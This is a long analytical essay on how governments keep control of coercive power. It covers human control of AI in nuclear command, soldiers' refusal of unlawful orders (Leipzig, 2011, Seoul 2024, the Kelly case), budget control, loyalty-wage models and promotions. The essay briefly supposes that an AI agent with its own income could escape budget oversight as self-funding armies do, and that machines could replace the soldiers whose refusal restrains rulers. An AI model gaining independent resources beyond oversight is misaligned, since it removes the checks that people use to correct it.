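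The phrase "in the loop" is vague. The US Defense Department has used it since 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise each target, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. In nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically covered not only the launch decision but also the checking and analysis of information from warning systems. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found no shared understanding of "human control" or the related terms.

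AI is already part of the work that comes before a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps to analyse vast streams of data. If a president gave an order because of a wrong analysis, no lock would stop it, because the order would be genuine. A second War on the Rocks article argues that errors and excessive speed can therefore raise the risk of escalation whether or not humans stay in the loop.

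Nuclear states have been reluctant to let others define the principle. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged the nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

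RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gives their reasons. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it feared would lead to a "global governance regime". These votes suggest that the governments want to decide for themselves what their promises require, but don't show that they want machines to launch missiles.

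The two most powerful signatories, the United States and China, have kept talking. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His account covers more kinds of force than the 2024 statement but does not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

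By late 2026 the principle has wide support but no agreed means of enforcement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments find it easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves but have not formally renounced them. Older nuclear agreements offer little help. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

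In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls for a formal and preferably binding commitment, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These would be a new kind of lock, restraining software instead of the officer whom Kennedy didn't want to trust. Perry World House thinks people overstate the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up, because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb the technology, and they are slow.

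## The view that the last safeguard is a soldier's refusal

If a president tells the army to arrest the parliament, a well-designed command system will deliver the order promptly. But people still have to carry it out, and they may refuse.

David Hume made this argument in a 1741 essay, writing that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his mamluks "like men, by their opinion". In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory of protest. He argued that a ruler's power consists of the cooperation of clerks, police and soldiers, and that a movement can defeat him by getting them to withdraw it.

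A ruler doesn't need everyone's cooperation, though, and he can often replace the people who refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led the army into the city in June, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people.

### What the law asks of a soldier

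Soldiers in most democracies have a legal duty to refuse some orders, but it is narrower than people often suppose. The American rules are typical. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it risks conviction. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can plead obedience as a defence, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

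| The order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | He commits an offence, even if he sincerely thought the order unlawful |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | He normally has a defence | No offence, provided a judge later agrees with him |
| Manifestly unlawful | He is guilty of the crime | He has done his duty |

The cases that matter most in practice are those where a soldier isn't sure whether an order is lawful. He is legally safer if he obeys, because obedience gives him a defence and refusal makes him depend on a judge's later opinion. Michael New, an American army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he thought the order unlawful. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful, and the court-martial gave New a bad-conduct discharge.

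Courts reserve the bottom row for orders that are unmistakably unlawful. In 1956 Israeli border police shot nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. The trial court said that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a black flag flying over it. An American court-martial likewise convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he had followed orders.

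These are cases of killing, and a private can see that shooting a child is a crime. He is much less able to tell whether a declaration of emergency meets the conditions in the constitution. He would normally rely on his commander, who would ask a military lawyer. The 2025 dismissals that Brooks describes matter here partly because they included the top uniformed lawyers of the American services.

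### Leipzig, October 1989

East Germany's government had publicly supported the Chinese crackdown in Beijing, and by October 1989 many people expected a similar one at home. On Monday 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. A local newspaper had printed a letter in which a militia commander offered to defend socialism with weapons if necessary.

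The conductor Kurt Masur, two other public figures and three local Communist Party secretaries issued an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers carried across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask what to do. Krenz said he would call back but had not done so by the time the crowd reached the main station, so Hackenberg and the local police chief held their forces back. Krenz approved the decision afterwards. The march remained peaceful, the party removed its leader Erich Honecker nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

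Historians have found no order to shoot that night, although people often tell this as a story of soldiers who refused to fire. Some militiamen had failed to turn out, and officials had reason to doubt the rest. Soviet troops, who had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, stayed in their barracks. Doubt about obedience seems to have restrained officials before anyone tested it, because neither Hackenberg nor Krenz wanted to give an order that might fail or that he might have to answer for later. If that is right, a count of actual refusals understates how much the possibility of refusal restrains rulers. The effect is hard to prove, though, because the order never came.

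### Tunisia, Egypt and Syria in 2011

The Arab uprisings of 2011 come closer to a comparison, because large crowds faced long-established rulers in several countries within a few months.

Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had kept his army small and relied on the police, who shot protesters in several towns. The army's chief, Rachid Ammar, is widely said to have refused an order to fire, but there is little evidence that he received one. The disobedience of a police officer, Samir Tarhouni, is better documented. On 14 January Tarhouni, who led an anti-terrorist unit, went to Tunis airport without orders and detained the president's in-laws as they tried to leave. He let other units believe that he was acting on instructions, and some joined him. Ben Ali flew out of the country that evening.

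In Egypt the army took up positions in Cairo on 28 January and announced three days later that it would not use force against the people. Its generals had their own reasons for this, since they disliked President Hosni Mubarak's apparent plan to hand power to his son Gamal, a businessman from outside the army, and had large economic interests to protect. When Mubarak resigned on 11 February, a council of generals took over the government, although the constitution did not provide for this.

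Bashar al-Asad's government in Syria survived the same year. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, many of them Sunni conscripts whom their commanders had sent against mostly Sunni crowds. Deserters described orders to fire on unarmed people and the execution of comrades who refused. Asad relied on the units he trusted most, above all the Fourth Division, which his brother effectively ran and which drew heavily on the Alawite minority. His father had built the security forces this way to stop coups, and it also protected the government when soldiers refused orders. The government lasted until December 2024, when soldiers across the country abandoned their posts and it fell in under two weeks.

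So soldiers' ties to the crowd seem to matter a great deal, and Egypt's experience suggests that refusal is less likely without them. In August 2013, after the army had removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters at one sit-in in Cairo. Many of the same people had given and carried out orders in 2011, but by 2013 they regarded the crowd as an enemy faction, and the army's own leaders had chosen the policy.

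A soldier also has to guess what his comrades will do, much as officers do during a coup. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of behaviour in 1978, with riots as his main example. It can be applied to a company of 100 soldiers in which one will refuse an order even if nobody else does, a second will refuse if one other has, a third if two others have, and so on. The first refusal sets off the second, and eventually all 100 refuse. If the second soldier instead waits for two others, nobody follows the first, and his commander arrests him. The remaining soldiers then fire, even though the company dislikes the order almost as much as the one that mutinied. This makes refusal very hard to predict, and it gives a commander good reason to punish the first refuser quickly and in public.

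### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter shortly before midnight.

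South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it, which means 151 of 300. Members climbed fences to get in, while staff piled furniture against the doors and crowds outside obstructed the soldiers. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to lift martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The troops began to leave, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

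Several commanders later testified that they had declined to carry out instructions. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, said Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak did not have his men force their way into the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command received a similar instruction from his superior, but told troops on their way to the Assembly to stop short of a bridge over the Han River. The military's counterintelligence command sent officers to the election commission, but they dawdled, some in convenience stores.

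On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court's eight judges voted unanimously to remove Yoon from office. The court found that no emergency had justified martial law and that he had used soldiers to obstruct the Assembly. Yoon had argued that the episode was brief and did little harm. The court answered that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police performed their duties passively, and that Yoon could take no credit for either.

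Criminal courts then convicted the people who had given the orders. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in prison. In February it convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life. His defence minister received 30 years, and the national police chief, whose officers had blocked the gates, received 12. These verdicts should make senior officials more afraid to obey such an order. They also make future refusals harder to interpret, because an official may refuse mainly to avoid prison.

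That problem already arises with the South Korean commanders at the National Assembly in 2024, who had reasons of both conscience and prudence to go slowly. They knew that cameras were broadcasting everything they did, and that South Korea had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for a coup in 1979 and the massacre of protesters at Gwangju in 1980.

The vote and the soldiers' reluctance depended on each other. If the troops had moved at full speed, they might have emptied the chamber before 151 members reached it. But without a vote, an officer who held back would have been disobeying a president whose declaration he had no authority to judge. Thousands of people learned from the vote, at the same time and on constitutional authority, that the operation had to end. In a country where no institution can meet and rule within hours, soldiers would have to rely on their own view of the law.

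### Officers who choose which orders to obey

Officers can also refuse to obey a good government. In March 1914 the British government was preparing to give Ireland self-government and thought it might need troops against armed resistance in Ulster. At the Curragh camp near Dublin, 57 of the 70 officers in a cavalry brigade said they would rather accept dismissal than take part. The war minister gave them a written assurance that they would not have to. The cabinet disowned the assurance and he resigned, but it was now clear that the government might not be able to use its army to enforce an act of Parliament.

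Soldiers' refusal can also help a coup. When rebel troops marched on Berlin in March 1920 in support of Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, most of the German army's leaders refused to use force against fellow soldiers, and the elected government had to flee. A general strike and civil servants' refusal to work for Kapp defeated him within days.

Defenders of the duty to refuse can reply that it applies only to manifestly unlawful orders. It does not protect an officer who thinks a policy unwise or dislikes the people it benefits. The officer must also refuse openly and submit to a court, which makes the final decision under the law. The duty would not have protected the officers at the Curragh, because enforcing an act of Parliament is not a crime.

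This is a good but incomplete answer, because many of the refusals that people admire would fail the test too. The South Korean officers who lingered in convenience stores shirked, in Feaver's sense, rather than refusing openly. People admire them because the order was bad. An army that has learned to shirk well could also shirk a lawful order it disliked, and ministers would find it hard to prove.

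### Seizures of power that nobody has to refuse

Many seizures of power never involve an order that a soldier could recognise as criminal. Adolf Hitler became chancellor by appointment in January 1933, and two months later a parliament from which he had excluded the Communists voted him the power to make laws without it. The army only had to stay in its barracks. A ruler who takes small, arguably legal steps needs a few active supporters and many people who do nothing. At each step an officer knows that resisting is risky but is unsure whether going along is wrong, and by the time the wrong is clear it may be too late to resist.

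ACOUP describes American civil-military relations as a bargain among three parties. The military stays out of domestic politics, civilian leaders don't use it there, and the public gives it unusual trust. As long as civilians keep their part of the bargain, American soldiers rarely get an order that tests their loyalty to the constitution. In June 2025 the Trump administration sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles to support its immigration policy, and Brooks notes that lawyers hotly contested whether such deployments were legal. The troops mostly guarded buildings and escorted federal agents, work far removed from the massacre at My Lai. In September, after a trial and nearly three months, a federal judge ruled that the government had used them illegally, and the government appealed. A soldier would have had to judge the order's legality on the day it was given.

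Brooks also questions whether soldiers' refusal still matters most. She argues that the military is no longer the only or even the main means of large-scale coercion, and lists cyberattacks, disinformation, financial manipulation and AI, among others. A small technical staff can operate some of these. Sharp's argument weakens as a ruler needs fewer people, and would weaken further if machines replaced the soldiers.

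### The American dispute over a reminder

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, published a video addressed to people still serving. They said that threats to the Constitution were coming from home as well as abroad, and told viewers, "You must refuse illegal orders." President Trump called this seditious behaviour "punishable by death". In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the six.

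One of them, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, is a retired Navy captain with a military pension, which keeps him subject to military law. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* reports that Hegseth relied on two articles of military law, which forbid conduct unbecoming an officer and conduct that harms good order and discipline. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), the censure covered both the video and Kelly's criticism of the National Guard deployments, the dismissal of senior officers, and strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. In one case, a second strike was made on two survivors of the first. The Defense Department's own manual on the law of war gives an order to fire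 on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, but the administration maintains that the strikes were lawful.

Neither side denies that troops must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The government complains that Kelly described lawful operations as illegal and so encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. In court it relied on the doctrine that members of the armed forces have weaker free-speech rights because of what the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) calls their "fundamental obligation for obedience and discipline". The government's worry has some basis, because the video named no particular order, and a young soldier who took it as an invitation to judge orders for himself would face the court-martial alone.

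Kelly's supporters reply that he only described the law. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* reports that 41 former military leaders, including former Army and Navy secretaries, joined a veterans' group in a brief that called his remarks a "restatement of a settled principle of military law". They also warned that punishing him would deter other veterans from speaking. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly*, an opinion article, argues that the video's vagueness helps Kelly, since nobody can incite disobedience to an order that does not exist. It adds that Kelly is outside the chain of command and that overseeing the military is part of a senator's job.

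On 12 February 2026 Judge Richard Leon temporarily barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. The government appealed later that month, as OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026) reports. Three appeals judges heard the case on 7 May. Two seemed likely to uphold Leon's order and the third, Karen Henderson, seemed sympathetic to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). Henderson's doubts concerned a press conference on 1 December, where Kelly said the six had wanted to "head something off at the pass". The government's lawyer agreed with her that Kelly meant the National Guard deployments to cities. Just Security points out that all the deployments at issue had begun by 10 October, weeks before the video.

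The courts are deciding whether Senator Kelly, a retired officer, may remind troops of their duty. A ruling for Kelly would leave that duty as narrow as before, and a soldier who relied on it would still bear the risk of being wrong. One official in this case has apparently already faced that risk. According to Just Security, Hegseth reportedly told the Navy secretary, John Phelan, to punish Kelly despite the judge's ruling. Phelan refused and later lost his job.

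## Whether control of the budget secures obedience

A legislature that fears what an army might do can refuse to pay for it, without waiting for soldiers to refuse an order. Britain and the United States have tried to make this easier by letting an army's money or legal basis expire unless the legislature renews it.

### Support that expires

James II kept a large army in peacetime. After his overthrow, the English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. In the same year a regiment still loyal to James mutinied, and Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let courts-martial try soldiers for mutiny and desertion. The Act lasted about seven months, and Parliament renewed it in most years for nearly two centuries, so a monarch who wanted to discipline soldiers lawfully had to keep calling Parliament.

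The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies but bars it from appropriating money for them for more than two years at a time, which is also the term of the House of Representatives. Each newly elected House therefore has to decide whether to keep funding the army. Funding for the navy has no such limit, probably because a navy is of little use for ruling a country.

Both arrangements let the legislature exert control by doing nothing. A president can veto a bill to disband the army, but not Congress's failure to fund it. In June 1973 Richard Nixon vetoed a bill that would have cut off money for bombing Cambodia. But he needed Congress to pass spending bills to keep the government running, so he accepted a cut-off date of 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day.

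In Britain, the Armed Forces Act 2006 is now the law that expires unless Parliament renews it. Both Houses must approve an order each year to keep it in force, and Parliament must pass a new Act every five years. The *Armed Forces Act 2021* (2021) set the present limit at the end of 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), the 2006 Act contains nearly all the rules on command, discipline and military justice, along with rules on enlistment and pay. Parliament votes separately on the forces' funding and on a maximum size for each service. If the Act lapsed, the forces could still have money, but commanders would lose most of their legal power to punish disobedience.

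The new bill would allow renewal until the end of 2031. The House of Lords was still considering amendments on 1 December 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026). Parliament is used to finishing close to the deadline, since the last renewal became law on 15 December 2021, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2021). The renewal procedure began as a check on the king's army, but Parliament now also uses it to seek better conditions for service personnel. This year's argument has partly been about housing, and Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that peers defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 to demand better homes for them.

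A threat to let the army lapse is hard to believe when nobody wants to carry it out, and governments have found ways around it. England kept an army for several years after 1698 with no Mutiny Act in force. American government lawyers decided in 1904 that the two-year limit doesn't cover buying weapons, and an 1861 law lets the military obtain food, fuel and other necessities on credit when appropriations run out. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, Donald Trump had the troops paid with money Congress had appropriated for research. Congress still fights over defence. In July 2026 the House passed a $1.15 trillion defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*), though the bill sets policy and doesn't itself provide the money.

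Expiring support is better at stopping a government from misusing an obedient army than at stopping an army from disobeying. Plotters can finish a coup long before the army runs out of fuel. Stopping an army's pay can also provoke it. In 1647, after winning a civil war against Charles I, the English Parliament tried to disband much of its New Model Army while still owing the soldiers many months' wages. They refused to disband, and marched into London that August. In December 1648 the army arrested or shut out the members of Parliament who opposed it. Pay was only one of the soldiers' grievances, but it was the one nearly all of them shared.

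### The loyalty wage

Military spending gives officers the means to act when it buys tanks and fuel, and something to lose when it funds their pay. Cutting the budget can therefore make an army both weaker and angrier. *Soldiers or politicians?* (Leon 2014) models how spending affects the army's means to act. In the model, higher military spending in countries with weak institutions makes victory in war more likely, but it also makes coups more likely to succeed.

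The second function has a price, which a simple calculation can give. Suppose a coup succeeds with probability *p*. An officer who joins gains *V* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. He stays loyal when his extra pay is at least

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Let *V* be 100 and *L* be 50. If the coup has a 30 per cent chance of success, joining is worth 30 − 35 = −5 to him, so he needs no extra pay. At 50 per cent, joining is worth 50 − 25 = 25, and the government has to pay him an extra 25 to keep him loyal. At 70 per cent, it has to pay an extra 55. The government has to pay extra once *p* exceeds one third, and each further percentage point adds 1.5 per officer who might join.

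So if a government buys tanks that raise a coup's chances from 30 to 50 per cent, it should add 25 per officer to the price of the tanks. A presidential guard that brought the chances back down to 30 per cent would save the same amount. (How much strength a government can safely fund also depends on its enemies abroad.)

The formula assumes that an officer who joins the plot loses the bonus even if the plot succeeds. If the new rulers would keep paying it, the bonus gives him much less reason to stay loyal. At a 50 per cent chance of success, it would take a bonus of 50 instead of 25 to keep him loyal, because half the time he would collect both the prize and the bonus. A general pay rise is thus a rather expensive way to buy loyalty to the current government, because any future government would probably continue it.

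### Why officers may not believe the promise

A wage meant to buy loyalty also has to continue over time. An officer who stays out of a coup gives up his chance immediately, while the government pays him over many years and may stop when it feels safe.

Besley and Robinson's *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (2010) studies governments that know a strong army may later turn on them. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the argument in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), a ruler can't commit to paying the wage that an army of the best size would require if groups in society fight hard enough over public spending. He therefore keeps a smaller army and accepts that the country will be worse defended. McMahon and Slantchev object that the ruler always avoids a coup in this model, so it can't explain why coups happen.

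Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that officers may stage a coup to prevent democracy from taking hold because they foresee cuts to the army. In their account, a dictator who uses his army against his own people has to pay it well. A new democracy has no such need and can't bind itself not to cut the army later.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the promise is so hard to make. A government can't disband an army overnight, and as long as the army exists it can threaten a coup, which gives the government a good reason to keep paying. They add that officers can easily see the military budget and usually help write it, so a government could hardly cheat them in secret.

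This objection is strong if the government breaks its promise all at once, but weaker if it can reduce the army gradually. In the example above, officers can demand 25 each while a coup has a 50 per cent chance. If the government lowers that chance to 30 per cent by retiring some officers and moving others away from the capital, the rest can no longer demand anything. Officers who see this coming have reason to act while they are still strong.

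Something similar happened to the American officers who backed Congress at Newburgh in March 1783. Congress replaced their promised half-pay for life with five years' full pay, but it had no money and gave them certificates instead. In June several hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress met, and Congress moved to New Jersey. Most of the army went home that summer and could no longer threaten Congress. Many veterans sold their certificates for a small fraction of face value, so when Congress finally honoured the certificates in 1790, much of the money went to speculators.

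Appropriations that expire make the problem worse. They help Congress withhold resources from the army, but they also make the budget a poor way to reward loyalty, because a Congress that can't fund the army for more than two years at a time can't easily promise a lieutenant a good salary in twenty years. The United States partly gets around this by paying military pensions from a fund that doesn't depend on an annual vote.

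Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks how a ruler with no law above him could credibly make such a promise. In his model, a ruler needs captains to fight off challengers, who appear at random times. Between challenges, he is tempted to keep the captains' pay for himself. If the captains never talk to each other, he can cheat one and lose only that one's support. The captains know this, so they will believe him only if he keeps few of them. Myerson proves that such a ruler would always be better off with more captains than he can credibly retain.

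His solution is a court, where the captains meet and learn how the ruler has treated each of them. If he cheats one, they all desert him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country yields the ruler 100 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 10, and everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Ruler and challenger have equal forces, so each wins half the time. A captain will then fight if he is paid at least 5 a year.

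| Captains | Value to the ruler of paying them all | Value of paying nobody until the next challenger wins | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 533 | 400 | Pays |
| 8 | 400 | 400 | Is indifferent |
| 10 | 333 | 400 | Cheats |

The court makes the ruler easier to overthrow, but he still gains from it because people now believe his promises. A pay scale fixed by public law has some of the same effect, since all officers learn of any cut at the same time. But the court works only because the captains can overthrow the ruler together. A government that makes its promise credible in this way relies on its officers being able to act jointly against it, which rotation and rival forces are meant to prevent.

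### Spending and coups across countries

If low pay causes coups, countries that spend little on their armies should have more coups. Econlib (2016) summarises a 2014 study by Gabriel Leon of 153 countries from 1963 to 1999. The study found that coups were more likely when military spending was a relatively small share of national income, and that spending rose more after successful coups than after failed ones.

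*Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, by Bove and Nisticò, reached a similar result with a different method. It compared each country that had a coup with an artificial control group and found that successful coups greatly increased the share of income spent on defence. Where spending didn't rise, the coup had often led to democracy.

Both results suggest that some armies seize power to get money, but they don't prove it. A general who seized power for other reasons may still raise military spending afterward to buy off colleagues who might overthrow him.

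Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, found less support for the idea that money prevents coups. Military spending may affect the risk of a coup, but the risk also affects spending, so Collier and Hoeffler estimated the two together, using influences on spending such as neighbouring countries' military spending. Worldwide, military spending had no significant effect on the risk of a successful coup. That risk was about 1.6 per cent a year for an average country, roughly a quarter lower in a country twice as rich, and about 0.6 per cent where the law limited the president's time in office.

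They had better data for Africa, covering 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that never led to an attempt. Higher spending did reduce the risk of a successful coup there, but it had a weaker effect on attempts and plots.

Collier and Hoeffler also looked at how governments respond to the risk of a coup. Where the yearly risk was below about 9 per cent, a rise in it led governments to spend less on the military, presumably because a larger army contains more officers who might attempt a coup. Above 9 per cent, a rise led them to spend more. Collier and Hoeffler call this "grand extortion". In their model, officers threaten to make a coup more likely unless the budget goes up. The threat may get them purged, so it is worth making only where the risk is already high enough for the government to pay a lot.

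The same figures would appear if governments that feared a coup were building presidential guards, which also cost money. Collier and Hoeffler reject this explanation because governments worldwide respond to coup risk by cutting military spending. But most of those governments face a low risk, and under Collier and Hoeffler's own theory, governments at high risk behave differently. Extortion and counterbalancing therefore both remain possible explanations.

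Collier and Hoeffler's worldwide result is hard to reconcile with Leon's. Leon counted failed coups as well as successful ones, so both results could hold if low spending provoked attempts that mostly failed. But in Africa, Collier and Hoeffler found nearly the reverse, with spending doing more to prevent successful coups than attempts.

Neither study could test the loyalty wage directly, because total spending includes equipment as well as salaries. Collier and Hoeffler came closest, finding that at a given level of spending, governments that faced a higher risk of a coup kept fewer soldiers. These governments must have spent the difference on equipment or better pay, but the data couldn't show which.

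### Armies with an income of their own

An army that earns its own money weakens both functions of the budget. The legislature can't cut off its income, and its officers get paid whether or not they please the government. An AI agent with its own money would create the same difficulty. Pakistan, Egypt, Myanmar and Indonesia have all had armies that earned their own money, and outsiders don't know how much these armies earn.

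Pakistan's Fauji Foundation, a charity for former servicemen, began in 1954 with money left over from a fund for veterans of the Second World War. It now makes fertiliser, cement and breakfast cereal, among many other things. The army took power in 1958, and officers ruled for more than thirty of the next fifty years. During that time the army's welfare trusts and housing estates grew into a large part of the economy. The political scientist Ayesha Siddiqa argued in *Military Inc.* (2007) that officers gained these businesses through political power, and that the businesses gave them a reason to keep it.

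Egypt's officers overthrew the king in 1952, long before they had a business empire. In 1979, after peace with Israel, the government set up an organisation to make the army self-sufficient in food and other goods. The organisation soon also sold to civilians, and it expanded further after the coup of 2013. Under the 2014 constitution, the military's budget goes before parliament as a single figure. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi said in 2016 that the army accounted for at most 2 per cent of the economy, but many economists think the true share is far higher.

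Myanmar's army does most of its business through two conglomerates founded in 1990 and 1997, under military rule. In 2011 the outgoing junta also gave the commander-in-chief a special fund outside parliament's control. The elected party that took office in 2016, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, therefore couldn't have used the budget to discipline the army. The constitution also reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers. The army removed the elected government in February 2021.

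In an earlier episode in Myanmar, then called Burma, the army built a large business before it seized power in 1962. It opened a shop in 1951 to sell cheap goods to soldiers, and by 1960 the shop had become one of the country's largest businesses, with a bank and a shipping line. But the army had also run a caretaker government from 1958 to 1960, which helped the business grow. The generals nationalised the business soon after the coup, so they are unlikely to have taken power to protect it.

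Indonesian commanders were smuggling rubber and copra in the 1950s because their official budget didn't cover their costs. Under martial law in 1957, officers took over the management of many Dutch companies. General Suharto came to power about eight years later and ruled until 1998. The army had therefore found its own income before it took over the state, but it got the most valuable part by using powers that civilians had already given up.

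In most of these cases, large-scale ownership followed the loss of civilian control. But civilian control is harder to restore once officers have the businesses. Officers who expect to lose their businesses will accept worse odds in a coup, as will officers who expect a new guard to replace them. With the same gain of 100 from success and loss of 50 from failure, officers would want a better than one in three chance of success before joining a coup. If a reforming government means to take away an income worth 30 to each of them, they will join with a 14 per cent chance.

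Two countries have nevertheless taken businesses away from their armies without provoking a coup. By the 1990s, China's army ran thousands of companies, from hotels to airlines. In July 1998, Jiang Zemin ordered it to give them up, and it handed over most within a few months. The government raised the military budget to partly compensate the army. Indonesia's parliament passed a law in 2004 that gave the state five years to take over the army's businesses. By then the army had accepted Suharto's fall and the loss of its reserved seats in parliament. The state took over only some of the businesses, and the army kept many of its cooperatives and foundations, but it has obeyed elected presidents since 1998.

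## Whether control of promotions secures loyalty, and at what price

A government that doesn't dare stop an army's pay can still choose its commanders. That choice may matter more to an individual officer than the size of the budget, because officers of the same rank earn about the same and only promotion raises their pay by much.

### What an appointment does

Control of promotions lets a government choose who will command troops, whereas punishment works on officers who already do. By the time an officer is a candidate for general, his superiors have watched him for twenty years or more. The prospect of promotion also affects his conduct long before the decision, because a major who wants to be a general has to think about the people who will judge him. Britain gave up much of this influence when it sold commissions.

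Officers tend to be grateful to whoever promoted them. If a general could promote his own colonels, they would have some of the same reasons to follow him that Sulla's soldiers had. Most governments therefore don't let field commanders decide senior promotions.

Selecting officers for loyalty lowers their average ability, because it leaves fewer candidates to choose from. Suppose a ruler has 100 candidates whose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and he trusts only 12 of them. If he has one post to fill, the best of the 100 will score about 99 on average and the best of the 12 about 92. If he has ten posts to fill, the ten best of the 100 will average about 95 and the ten best of the 12 only about 58. A ruler can therefore fill a few key commands with friends without losing much ability, but he cannot fill a whole high command that way without losing a lot.

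### The American rules

In the United States no one person can make an officer a general. For promotions up to two-star rank, a board of at least five officers senior to the candidates reads their files and recommends those it thinks best qualified. The list then goes to the president, who can strike names from it, and the Senate has to confirm every promotion from major upwards. Three- and four-star posts need no board; the president nominates an officer for a particular job and the Senate confirms the appointment. An officer who loses that job and doesn't retire normally drops back to two stars.

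The most senior officers have fixed terms but no guarantee of completing them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff serves for four years from October of an odd-numbered year, so a new president inherits a chairman with more than two and a half years left in his term. But the president can replace him at any time. In peacetime a president generally can't expel an officer from the service itself without a court-martial.

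Promotion boards are close to what Huntington wanted, since officers judge other officers. They also let a service keep promoting people who think like its current leaders. The Senate's role gives Congress some control over promotions, which senators can use for purposes unrelated to the candidates. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama held up more than 400 promotions for most of the year because he objected to a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions.

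### Officers chosen by kinship

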